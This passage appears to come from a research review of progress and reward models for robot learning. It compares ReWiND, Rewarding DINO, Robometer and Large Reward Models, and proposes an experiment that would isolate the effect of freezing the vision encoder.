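The effect was larger on real robots. Wu and colleagues collected 60 attempts at each of four tasks, scored them, and trained the policy to imitate the better ones. Across 240 test attempts, success was 34% before this training, 48% with scores from the zero-shot model and 65% with scores from the trained progress model. The zero-shot model's scores made the policy worse on two tasks, including opening a drawer, but worked slightly better than the trained model's for pulling out a tissue. Adapting a reward model can therefore improve the policy, though this comparison doesn't separate the vision encoder's contribution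 from LoRA's.

### Why these systems don't settle the question

| Reward model | Pretrained networks | Data for reward training | Test of how much to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | DINOv2 and a text encoder, frozen | 100 simulated demonstrations and about 356,000 other robot recordings | None within the same design |
| Rewarding DINO | DINOv3 and a text encoder, frozen | 770 simulated attempts with exact rewards | None |
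| Robometer | 4-billion-parameter VLM, trained | More than a million attempts, many of them failures | LoRA against full fine-tuning, on RoboFAC only |
| Large Reward Models | 8-billion-parameter VLM, partly trained | Frames from 24 datasets | None |

Further down the table, the models are larger and mostly train on more varied data, and their vision encoders are not always frozen. Any of these differences could explain better rewards. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) add that such methods also differ in their inputs and in what their tests measure. For instance, a high correlation with time shows that a model can follow successful videos, but Robometer's progress-only version had a correlation of 0.93 in new scenes and still ranked attempts poorly.

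Rewarding DINO would be convenient for isolating the effect of freezing, because its encoder is small and its simulator supplies exact rewards. Researchers could train it on the same pairs with DINOv3 frozen, adapted with LoRA and fully fine-tuned, then compare the three versions on images from policies still in training.
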